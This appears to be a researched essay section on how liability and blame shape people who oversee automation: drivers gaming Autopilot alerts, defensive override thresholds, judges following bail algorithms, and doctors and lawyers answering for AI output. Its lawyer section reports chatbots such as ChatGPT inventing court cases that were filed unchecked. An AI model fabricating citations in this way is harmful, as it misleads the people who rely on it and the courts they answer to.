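If drivers misunderstand their role, one simple remedy is to explain it. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) cites advice to remind drivers that they "will likely be held responsible for whatever happens", and tests a training video based on a similar idea. One group watched this video, which lasted about eight minutes and emphasised the driver's role and the consequences of misusing the system. Another group watched a video of the same length about situations the automation could not handle, and a third got no training.

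Everyone then drove a simulator with partial automation. A tablet beside the wheel showed a distracting task, similar to searching for a song, and participants believed that part of their pay depended on how well they did it. An eye tracker set off a visual warning if they looked away from the road for three seconds, and beeps after four. Eight times, the car had to slow down for a hazard ahead, and half of those times the automation could not brake hard enough to avoid a crash.

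The published version, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), had 47 participants. When there was no visible sign of trouble on the road, drivers who had watched the responsibility video took fewer long glances at the tablet than either of the other groups. They also took over faster than drivers who had watched the video about the system's limits, but so did drivers with no training. This suggests that the limits video slowed drivers down rather than that the responsibility video sped them up.

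This study is the closest to an experiment on liability and attention, but DeGuzman varied what drivers were told about their role, not their legal exposure, because a simulated crash carries no legal liability. The participants also drove soon after watching the video. In an earlier online study, DeGuzman found few differences between the two kinds of training several weeks later. Even after training, about half of the online participants said they would be more likely to do something distracting with the automation on than with it off.

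In the AAA Foundation's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*, every type of training generally improved drivers' knowledge of the technology but had mixed effects on how they drove.

### Alerts and lockouts

Many cars also respond directly to inattention. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation and recorded them for a month. At the time, Autopilot judged attention only by whether it sensed the driver turning the wheel slightly. If it sensed nothing, the screen showed a small grey icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car started to beep. If the driver still did not respond, the car eventually slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

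In 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 alerts, and all but 72 ended at the silent first stage. The estimated rate of alerts that went past that stage fell from 4.2 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 1.5 in the fourth. There were nine lockouts in the first week, then four, two and one. Twelve of the 16 involved the same driver, who also became quicker to respond. Each lockout was an immediate and certain penalty, and three drivers disliked it enough to try to turn Autopilot back on, two of them two seconds after a lockout.

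But first-stage alerts became 26% more common over the month. Drivers were learning how long they could ignore the road before the car alerted them. In the seconds around these alerts, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. Time spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by nine points, as did time spent on things unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after an alert ended. In about 3% of cases, they silenced the alert with a knee or another part of the body.

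The alerts were also poor at detecting inattention. In about half of the first-stage alerts, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. The alert appeared on a central screen, so drivers looked away from the road to read it. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before an alert but only 56% during it.

IIHS president David Harkey blamed the design. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), he said that if people learn from a car that paying attention means nudging the wheel, "that's exactly what they'll do". Fourteen drivers are too few to estimate how common this is. The study also had no group without alerts, so some of the change may reflect growing familiarity with the car. But the drivers plainly learned the timing of the alerts, most of them within a week or two.

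A camera that follows the driver's eyes should be harder to fool, since it measures something closer to attention. In tests that DeGuzman cites, these systems took between 4.1 and 8.1 seconds on average to warn a driver who was looking away. At 65 mph, a car covers about 390 to 770 feet in that time. Looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026). DeGuzman had planned to warn drivers after two seconds, but people in pilot tests found such frequent alerts annoying. Drivers might also learn to trick the camera, since a glance at the road lasting 0.16 seconds was enough to reset the timer in DeGuzman's simulator.

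### How often does a lapse lead to a penalty?

An alert is a trivial punishment compared with a manslaughter conviction, but it is far more likely and comes far sooner. The rough calculation below illustrates the difference, using a hypothetical mileage and crash rate and the rate of lapses from the Tesla study.

- A driver covers 10,000 miles a year with the automation on. At the rate Mueller and colleagues recorded, this produces about 3,170 alerts, of which 48%, or about 1,500, come when both hands are off the wheel. Count each of those as a lapse.
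- Suppose the driver's inattention causes one crash every 500,000 miles. That is one crash every 50 years.
- Suppose one in seven of those crashes leads to a legal penalty for the driver. That is one penalty every 350 years.
- In 350 years the driver has about 525,000 lapses, so the chance that any one of them leads to a penalty is about 1 in 525,000.

If the penalty costs $50,000, each lapse costs the driver about ten cents on average. Even if the crash rate were ten times higher, each lapse would cost only about a dollar. The penalty can also come years after the lapse. Kevin Aziz Riad received his sentence about three and a half years after the crash in Gardena.

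The one-in-seven figure is also hypothetical, but the August 2026 study suggests it may be too high where a penalty depends on proving the driver was distracted. IIHS matched nearly 17,000 police-reported crashes in four states with data from safe-driving apps on drivers' phones. Drivers had been using their phones in the 30 seconds before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, but police recorded phone use in less than 1%. In the two-vehicle crashes, the apps detected 590 cases of drivers handling their phones, and police recorded 17.

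These figures cover ordinary driving as well as automated driving, and the wider totals include phones that were only showing a map. Nor do police have to notice a phone for a driver to be liable, because running into a stationary car is usually bad enough. But a driver who is mainly worried about being caught on the phone has little to fear from a police report. (Data from the car itself could change that, if investigators routinely obtained it.)

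Few drivers make calculations like these, but they do learn from experience. Each time a driver looks away and comes to no harm, looking away seems a little safer, and this may happen thousands of times before anything goes wrong. Drivers learn to discount the risk of a crash in the same way, even though a crash could kill them and is worse than most legal penalties. A larger fine probably won't keep someone's eyes on the road if the risk of dying doesn't.

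Liability is more likely to influence whether people turn the automation on, because that is a deliberate choice. The 41% of survey respondents who said they would rarely or never use such features if they were liable may have meant it. But AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation* found that between 2019 and 2025 American drivers increasingly preferred partial automation, trusted it more and had fewer concerns about it, even though Riad was prosecuted and convicted during those years.

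## When does accountability make an overseer defensive?

Liability may do little to keep drivers watching the road, but it could matter more to an overseer deciding whether to accept a recommendation, because she can protect herself at someone else's expense.

A decision is defensive if the person making it chooses the option that protects them from blame, although another option would serve the affected person better. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), add that the person has to know the other option is better. A manager who picks a worse option for the organisation by mistake is therefore not being defensive.

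Caution and defensiveness can look the same from outside. Suppose the credit officer asks an applicant for one more document. She is being cautious if she does it because a mistake could make him lose his flat, and defensive if she thinks the file is already clear and wants something to show her manager later. Defensive people can also take too many risks. Artinger and colleagues give the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis who thought an investment was overvalued but bought it because everyone else was buying.

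### The override threshold

A simple model shows how blame can affect the officer's choice. The system recommends refusing a loan, and she thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability p. She faces a penalty a if she accepts a wrong recommendation and a penalty r if she overrides a right one. Each penalty is how bad the consequence would be for her, whether an awkward meeting or dismissal, multiplied by the chance that it happens.

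Accepting the recommendation has an expected penalty of p × a, and overriding it has an expected penalty of (1 − p) × r. If she cares only about her own penalties, she overrides when:

p × a > (1 − p) × r

which is the same as:

p > r / (a + r)

If the penalties for a wrongful override and a wrongful acceptance are equal, an overseer overrides whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a wrongful override is four times as large, she has to be more than 80% sure that the system is wrong. If the penalty for a wrongful acceptance is four times as large, she only has to be more than 20% sure.

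To see how this affects applicants, suppose the system recommends 1,000 refusals. She sees little wrong in 700 of the files, and 5% of those refusals are mistakes. Another 200 look slightly odd, and 30% of those are mistakes. The last 100 look bad, and 70% of those are mistakes. Her estimates are accurate, and she is equally perceptive in every row of this table.

| Her penalties | She overrides when p is above | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful overrides | Total errors |
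|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 95 | 30 | 125 |
| Wrongful override costs four times as much | 0.8 | 165 | 0 | 165 |
| Wrongful acceptance costs four times as much | 0.2 | 35 | 170 | 205 |

Liability has changed the number and kind of errors the officer makes, but not her ability to spot them. Which row is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on the number of errors. If a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a bad loan, the last row has the least total harm, and an officer who overrides at 20% is being properly cautious. She is defensive only when her own penalties are out of proportion to the harm to others. In the middle row, for example, if the two errors are equally harmful, she is defensive because she refuses 100 people even though she thinks the system is probably wrong about each of them.

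Multiplying both penalties by ten doesn't change the threshold. Harsher liability might make her study the file more carefully, but once she has, only the ratio between the penalties matters.

At a bank, the risk of blame probably gives an overseer more reason to refuse loans than to approve them. If she approves a bad loan, it eventually defaults and her name is on the approval. Most people she wrongly refuses go elsewhere, and nobody finds out whether they would have repaid.

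### Passing the decision on

Overseers often have a third option, such as sending the file to a colleague or ordering another test. Suppose escalating a file causes the officer 2 units of trouble, and either kind of mistake brings a penalty of 10 units. She escalates when accepting and overriding both have an expected penalty above 2, which happens when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. That range covers the 300 doubtful files. If the bank raises the penalty for either mistake to 100, the range becomes 0.02 to 0.98, and she escalates all 1,000 files.

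So the size of the penalties does matter once she can escalate a case. Escalating is easy for her because most of the burden falls on the colleague who has to read the file and the applicant who has to wait. Defensive medicine works similarly. Artinger and colleagues cite a 2005 survey in which 93% of American doctors admitted to some form of it, such as ordering unnecessary scans.

Overseers can also try to avoid blame by doing nothing. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis describe public officials who avoid useful decisions, or make no decision at all, for fear of personal losses. They point out that much of administrative law guards against a different danger, officials who serve private interests.

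People can also avoid the problem by not using the AI. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of software developers, those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI carry it out. The odds of being willing were 18% lower for each extra unit on the accountability measure. One developer did not want AI to handle any of a task "given that I am accountable for it". Developers who felt accountable were still open to suggestions from AI, so their reluctance could be defensive or sensible, depending on how good the AI's work would have been.

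### Umpires under review

Tennis offers an unusually clean test of whether penalties change the mix of errors. From 2006, players at many professional tournaments could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system would show the whole stadium where the ball had landed. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared 109 men's matches played before challenges were allowed with 589 played after. Hawk-Eye recorded the ball in both periods, so they knew which original calls were wrong.

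The two possible mistakes have different consequences for the officials. If they call a ball "in" and the replay shows it was out, the point is over. If they wrongly call it "out", they stop a rally that should have continued, and the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point, probably in front of an annoyed player.

Once players could challenge calls, officials called more close balls in. For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls landing up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Across all balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The model predicts this shift towards "in" calls when a mistaken "out" call becomes more embarrassing than a mistaken "in" call.

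The comparison includes only seven tournaments from the earlier period, and when Almog and colleagues looked only at events in both periods, the shift was smaller and could have been chance. But within matches, officials also tended to avoid repeating the same kind of mistake after a public reversal, and they reacted more strongly when the mistake had been an "out" call.

### Judges and bail

In tennis the machine checks the human, but in Kentucky a machine advised judges before they decided whether an arrested person had to put up money to leave jail. Albright (2025) studied these judges in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and could mention whether an algorithm rated the person as a low, moderate or high risk for being rearrested or failing to appear in court. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation to release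 low-risk and moderate-risk people without money bail, while the algorithm's calculations stayed the same.

Albright's model of the judge resembles the override threshold. If a judge releases someone who is then rearrested, everyone can see the mistake, but if the judge sets bail the person can't pay, nobody can prove that the person would have behaved well outside. A judge who wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to be harsh. A recommendation to be lenient could reduce the criticism, because the judge can say the release followed official advice. But if recommendations only convey information, this one should not have changed judges' decisions, since they already had access to the risk level.

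In about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, the share of low- and moderate-risk people released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk people.

Part of that rise might have come from the information, because the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, though Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared cases just below the cut-off for high risk with cases just above it, before and after the law. The recommendation alone raised lenient decisions near the cut-off by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30% to 40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges could tell without an algorithm that these people were low risk.

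This is strong evidence that a recommendation affects decisions beyond the information it contains. The evidence that it does so by reducing blame is weaker, because Albright did not measure blame. Some judges may have deferred to the legislature, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it. In the April 2025 version of the paper, Albright attributes the effect to "reducing their liability", but the current abstract mentions only "changing the cost of certain decisions". The newer wording is better because judges are immune from damages claims and risk only their reputation and perhaps the next election.

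If blame is the explanation, the recommendation made Kentucky's judges less defensive because it protected them from criticism for releasing people. The credit officer's system would have the opposite effect. It recommends refusal, so refusing is safe for her, but if she lends and the borrower defaults, her manager can ask why she ignored the recommendation.

Elections make judges' accountability more immediate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detention seems to have improved safety very little. It is hard to see why the date of an election should make a defendant more likely to stay in jail, though one could argue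 in the judges' defense that elected officials should respond to voters.

Making judges more willing to override the algorithm would not necessarily help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The credit officer in the model always knows how likely the system is to be wrong, but real overseers often don't.

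### What managers admit

Umpires and judges do not explain their motives to researchers, so nobody can be sure that self-protection caused the changes in their decisions. Artinger and colleagues asked about motives directly in a survey of 950 managers at every level of a large German public administration. They explained what a defensive decision was and asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component.

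The average was 2.5. Eighty per cent of the managers admitted to at least one, and 17% to five or more. Managers reported fewer when their team treated failure as something to learn from instead of looking for someone to blame, and when people felt able to raise problems with their superiors.

These figures are rough. Managers may have under-reported, and those with the most to hide may not have taken part or forwarded the invitation. But the question opened with a statement that such decisions were frequent, which may have encouraged managers to admit to some. Some of their examples also fit the definition poorly. One manager had kept a poor IT supplier because nobody made the effort to find a better one, which sounds more like laziness than self-protection.

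The managers' motives are more relevant to liability than the totals. In the 298 usable examples, the most common reason for a defensive decision was avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates (35%), followed by pressure from superiors (19%). One manager gave a job to a weaker internal candidate because superiors wanted it. Legal consequences were not an important reason for most managers. Protecting overseers from lawsuits might therefore still leave many of them defensive if managers punished them for slowing things down.

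The survey can't show that a culture of blame causes defensive decisions, but a later experiment supports part of that claim. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave 315 managers in a large organisation different workplace scenarios. Managers made more defensive decisions when the scenario had both a team in which it was unsafe to admit mistakes and a leader who lacked authenticity. Either a safe team or an authentic leader was enough to prevent the increase.

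### Looking objective or looking lazy

None of those managers was overseeing an AI system. In experiments with algorithms, being accountable can make people rely on the algorithm either more or less.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 people online to imagine they owned a house and estimate its value. Half were deciding whether to sell it. The others were reporting its value on a loan application, which somebody else would check, and felt slightly more pressure to justify themselves. Each person then saw a valuation 6% lower than their own, from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, and could revise their estimate.

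The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

Weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

People score 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Among people who knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, those deciding whether to sell gave its advice an average weight of 0.53, and those filling in the loan application gave it 0.72. For someone who first valued a house at $300,000, the final figure would be about $290,500 with the first weight and about $287,000 with the second.

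Telling people that 90% of the algorithm's valuations were accurate nearly removed the difference, with weights of 0.65 and 0.70. The figure made sellers trust the algorithm more, but it did not have this effect on people filling in the loan form. The same figure greatly increased their reliance on the human agent. Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted this because they expected accountable people to notice the 10% of errors and judge a machine more harshly for them than they would a person.

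Accountable people may have relied on the algorithm more because its answer is easy to defend. In a follow-up with 101 people who all filled in the loan form, 54% chose the algorithm over the agent when their goal was an objective estimate, but 63% chose the agent when their goal was an accurate one. Relying on the algorithm for this reason could be defensive, but the experiment can't show whether it was, because the advice was always 6% below the person's own guess and there was no correct value to compare it with.

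In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) had 220 people identify 50 blurred pictures, a task with correct answers. After each answer, they saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. Everyone then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half knew beforehand that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

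That was enough to make them switch 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They accepted a lower chance of winning money to avoid looking dependent on a machine in front of a stranger they would probably never meet again.

These results are consistent if people are guessing what their audience wants. A lender wants an objective valuation, so using an algorithm looks responsible. Someone checking how often people copied the AI may see copying as lazy. In Almog's experiment, only acceptances of the AI's advice were reviewed, and people accepted it less often. An employer that reviews only overrides should therefore expect fewer overrides.

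Following an AI's advice may also protect people less than they hope. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), 633 participants judged people who had followed or defied advice, and could pay to punish them. Participants considered people who followed a human's advice less responsible than those who followed an AI's, but did not punish those who followed a human any less.

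### When only overrides need a reason

The UK Home Office uses a system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases for immigration action. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, is based on documents the group obtained after a year of requests. The documents show that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. A rejected recommendation can also be changed for longer than an accepted one. Privacy International asks what is to stop officials from approving whatever the system recommends, since that is less work.

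According to a document from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office responded that a member of staff considers each recommendation and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". The absence of targets removes one kind of pressure, but rejecting a recommendation still takes extra work.

The model can include that work. If writing an explanation costs the overseer k, she overrides only when:

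p > (r + k) / (a + r)

If both penalties are 10 and k is 2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This fits the emissions-data experiment, in which people flagged fewer of the AI's errors when they had to type in a correction.

The record of an override can matter more than the work of typing it. Suppose a wrongful override and a wrongful acceptance each carry a penalty of 10 if a manager discovers them. Every override record includes a name and a reason, so the manager traces every wrongful one. Acceptances leave little trace, so the manager discovers only one wrongful acceptance in four. The overseer's expected penalty is then 10 for a wrongful override and 2.5 for a wrongful acceptance, and her threshold for overriding is 0.8, although the rules treat both mistakes alike.

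Employers can have good reasons for logging overrides, such as finding out where the system fails. Where overseers often override a good system for bad reasons, as the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did, making overrides slightly harder may even help. But the employer should do this deliberately, after comparing the overseers' errors with the system's. An employer that wants a neutral record can log both acceptances and overrides, and question overseers about decisions picked at random, as the bank could with the credit officer.

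### In defence of covering yourself

Some of what people do to protect themselves also protects others. If the credit officer writes down that the system has confused two people with similar names, the note may save her job, and it also helps the next applicant with a common name. A second opinion protects her from blame because a colleague might catch her mistake, which also helps the applicant.

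In the example of the 1,000 files, suppose a second reviewer takes ten minutes per file and always gets it right. Reviewing the 300 doubtful files takes 50 hours and prevents 90 of the errors that the officer would make with equal penalties, at about 33 minutes each. Reviewing the other 700 takes nearly 117 hours and prevents 35 errors, at 200 minutes each. Those 200 minutes of a reviewer's time cost far less than the €8,000 deposit that the applicant in the earlier example lost, though the bank would probably call the second batch a waste of time. On these numbers, an officer who escalates everything out of fear benefits the applicants.

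By Artinger and colleagues' definition, an overseer who escalates a case is being defensive only if she believes that escalating is the worse option. That seems right, because employers can easily dismiss checks they do not want to pay for as "defensive". The overseer's motives also matter less to an applicant than whether somebody reads his letter.

This argument assumes, though, that the second reviewer is good and that the wait is harmless. If she receives 1,000 files at once and has two minutes for each, she will miss things too, and some applicants will lose their flats while they wait. And if the bank blames her more for overriding than for agreeing, she has the same reason as the officer to approve the refusal.

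## What has happened to doctors, lawyers and engineers who must check AI output?

Many people already do a version of the hypothetical credit officer's job. Doctors read scans that software has already read, lawyers sign briefs that a chatbot helped to write, and engineers answer for changes that an AI agent made. American courts have fined or disciplined well over a hundred of these lawyers. Most of the evidence about doctors comes from mock jurors, and the evidence about engineers and office staff comes from interviews and company statements.

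### When a doctor disagrees with the machine

An AI's advice can be right or wrong, and the doctor can accept or reject it.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts | Patient does well | Patient suffers harm because the doctor relied on bad advice |
| Doctor rejects | Patient suffers harm because the doctor ignored good advice | Patient does well because the doctor caught the error |

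Lawsuits normally arise only when a doctor accepts an AI's wrong answer or overrules a correct one. A doctor who catches the AI's error gets no credit in court, because no patient is injured and so there is no case. A doctor who wants to protect herself needs to know which of the two mistakes juries judge more harshly.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran an experiment with a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the AI's advice was wrong when the doctor accepted it and right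 when the doctor rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less risk of liability.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants. They also ran it with German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts usually leave the decision to a jury.

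| What the doctor did | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a scale that stops at 7.)

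Both American samples were hardest on the doctor who rejected an AI's advice to give the standard dose, and so departed from both the advice and normal practice. Legal scholars had expected doctors to take the biggest risk when they followed an AI away from standard care, because malpractice law favours customary practice. But the 2020 sample was even slightly kinder to a doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice than to one who ignored the AI and gave the usual dose. By 2023 that difference could have been due to chance, and the gap between accepting and rejecting the standard dose had shrunk from 1.9 points to 0.7.

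Nearly all the averages are above 4, the middle of the scale. Most people thought these doctors had behaved reasonably even though the patient was harmed, which would be unlikely if jurors automatically blamed the human. But these participants, like those in the car-crash experiments, were given only a short story.

### The scan that the AI flagged

In a randomised study by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors sided against a radiologist more often when an AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the study, in which jurors read about a radiologist who overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. 2 Minute Medicine (2025) gives the figures. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the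 bleed, and 73% when the AI had flagged it. The difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance. In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, and about 65% did otherwise.

Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". An AI that disagrees with the radiologist makes the radiologist's legal position much worse, but one that agrees provides no measurable protection. The disagreement is also easy to prove. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, an article on stress in the profession.

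A radiologist who thinks a flag is a false alarm therefore has good reason not to override it unless she is very sure. If she goes along with a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary follow-up test and probably never sues, but if she dismisses the flag and is wrong, she may face a jury like this one.

Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong can reduce the penalty. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, Bernstein and colleagues told some participants its false omission rate, which is the share of the scans it clears that are actually abnormal. About a third of them sided with the patient, compared with half of those who weren't told. That makes sense if the rate is low, because a bleed that a good system missed was probably hard to see. If the AI had flagged the scan, the radiologist would want jurors to know how many of its flags are false, because someone who has correctly dismissed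 forty false alarms in a week seems much less reckless for dismissing the next flag.

The order of work matters too. Penn State Health News (2026) describes a follow-up study, published in *Nature Health* in March, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care when she had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when she had looked once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

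In the second version, the radiologist read the scan once without help and again after the AI flagged it, and missed the bleed both times. The patient was no better off, but jurors gave the radiologist credit for the procedure. It may deserve some credit, because a doctor who looks first without help can't simply copy the machine. But she has also committed herself to an opinion before seeing the flag, and may then defend it. Reading every scan twice also takes time, and the hospital decides how many scans she must read in a shift.

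### Are clinicians liability sinks?

In 2024 the British doctor Tom Lawton and his colleagues warned that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI, meaning that they could face legal claims in place of the people who built and bought the system.

*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* explains that most legal experts regard current AI systems as tools, so the professional remains responsible for the final decision. A doctor who carelessly follows a bad recommendation can be liable, just as if she had misread a test. As the tools improve, using them may become part of the standard of care, and then a doctor can also be liable for ignoring a good recommendation. The manufacturer can argue that it only gave advice, and in America the learned intermediary rule may support that argument.

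Doctors tend to expect the blame when they rely on an AI that is wrong. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought it was "still the psychiatrist's fault" if a colleague trusted the machine and a patient died by suicide. Radiologists are more divided. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI's bad result, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

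The argument overlooks that a doctor can be responsible for a decision without being negligent. A doctor who reasonably follows a recommendation that turns out to be wrong has not breached her duty, and participants in the chemotherapy experiments mostly seemed to agree. Doctors also don't usually pay damages themselves, because the NHS covers negligence claims against its staff in England and most American doctors have malpractice insurance. But they still have to face any complaint to their licensing body, and years of worry while a case drags on.

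Courts have so far done little to settle the question of liability. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* observed that they had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. In 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford reviewed American cases about injuries from software and found that few involved AI. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 still used hypothetical lawsuits, so the evidence supports the liability sink better as a prediction about doctors than as a description of what has happened to them.

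### Lawyers and the cases that never existed

Courts have already dealt with real cases involving lawyers who used AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, quotes a federal appeals court's explanation that lawyers must "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the cases they cite. On the use of AI, another judge wrote that a lawyer's responsibility "is not diminished in the least when the machine goes rogue".

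The first famous breach was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). An airline had asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a passenger's injury claim, and the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to help write their reply. The reply cited nine cases that did not exist. The lawyers had not realised that a chatbot could make up cases, but they kept defending the citations after the other side and the judge questioned them. The court found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

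Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. It also includes a few cases where the use of AI was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712 in late December 2025. By 23 November 2026 it was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

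These totals cover more than punished lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reviewed the 1,492 American entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Many of the lawyers received only a warning. Of the 587 entries, only 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000, including the other side's legal fees.

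### Did the sanctions work?

Vaquill counts 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine and a half months of 2026. Rodriguez concludes that sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, but entries might have risen faster without them.

Growth in the use of AI must explain part of the fiftyfold increase in two years. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private American firms were using generative AI for at least one purpose at work. But the number of users alone can't explain the whole increase unless only about 1% of lawyers were using AI in 2023. Each user may also have come to rely on it more.

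Detection has improved as well. Judges now know what invented cases look like, and some expect opposing lawyers to look for them. ABA Journal describes a California appeal in which the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side had not noticed the fabrications. Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker. He also started collecting cases in 2025, when people were sending him new ones as they happened, so he is more likely to have missed cases from 2023.

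Measuring deterrence properly requires knowing what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented material, but nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented American cases of AI hallucination with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. Clio sells software to lawyers and has an interest in a reassuring figure. Most of those 40 million cases probably never involved an AI-written brief, and some invented citations must have gone unnoticed.

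The count has started to fall. Robert gives Charlotin's worldwide figures for 2026 as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. Some of that fall may disappear, because cases take time to reach the database. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 entries from earlier years. The database held only 712 entries in late December, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older cases during 2026, and he will presumably add more from this autumn.

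He credits the decline mostly to better AI tools, not fear of punishment. That is plausible, but penalties were also getting harsher, so the timing fits both explanations. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help. Both groups benefit from better tools, but only lawyers can lose a licence, so if sanctions are working, the lawyers' cases should be falling faster.

*A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's remark in February that the errors now often take the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. A real case that doesn't support the argument is much harder to spot than an invented one, which is easy to expose because nobody can find it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be errors that nobody has caught.

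Rodriguez thinks the fines are too small compared with what lawyers save by not checking. The individual fines he collected ranged from $250 to $7,500. Suppose a lawyer on a fixed fee would need two hours to check a brief and could earn $600 in that time. A $3,000 fine outweighs the saving only if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. This leaves out the embarrassment of being named in a published judgment, which is probably worse than the fine for many lawyers. But both deter lawyers only if getting caught seems likely, and for most of this period it probably didn't.

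### Why lawyers are a weaker case

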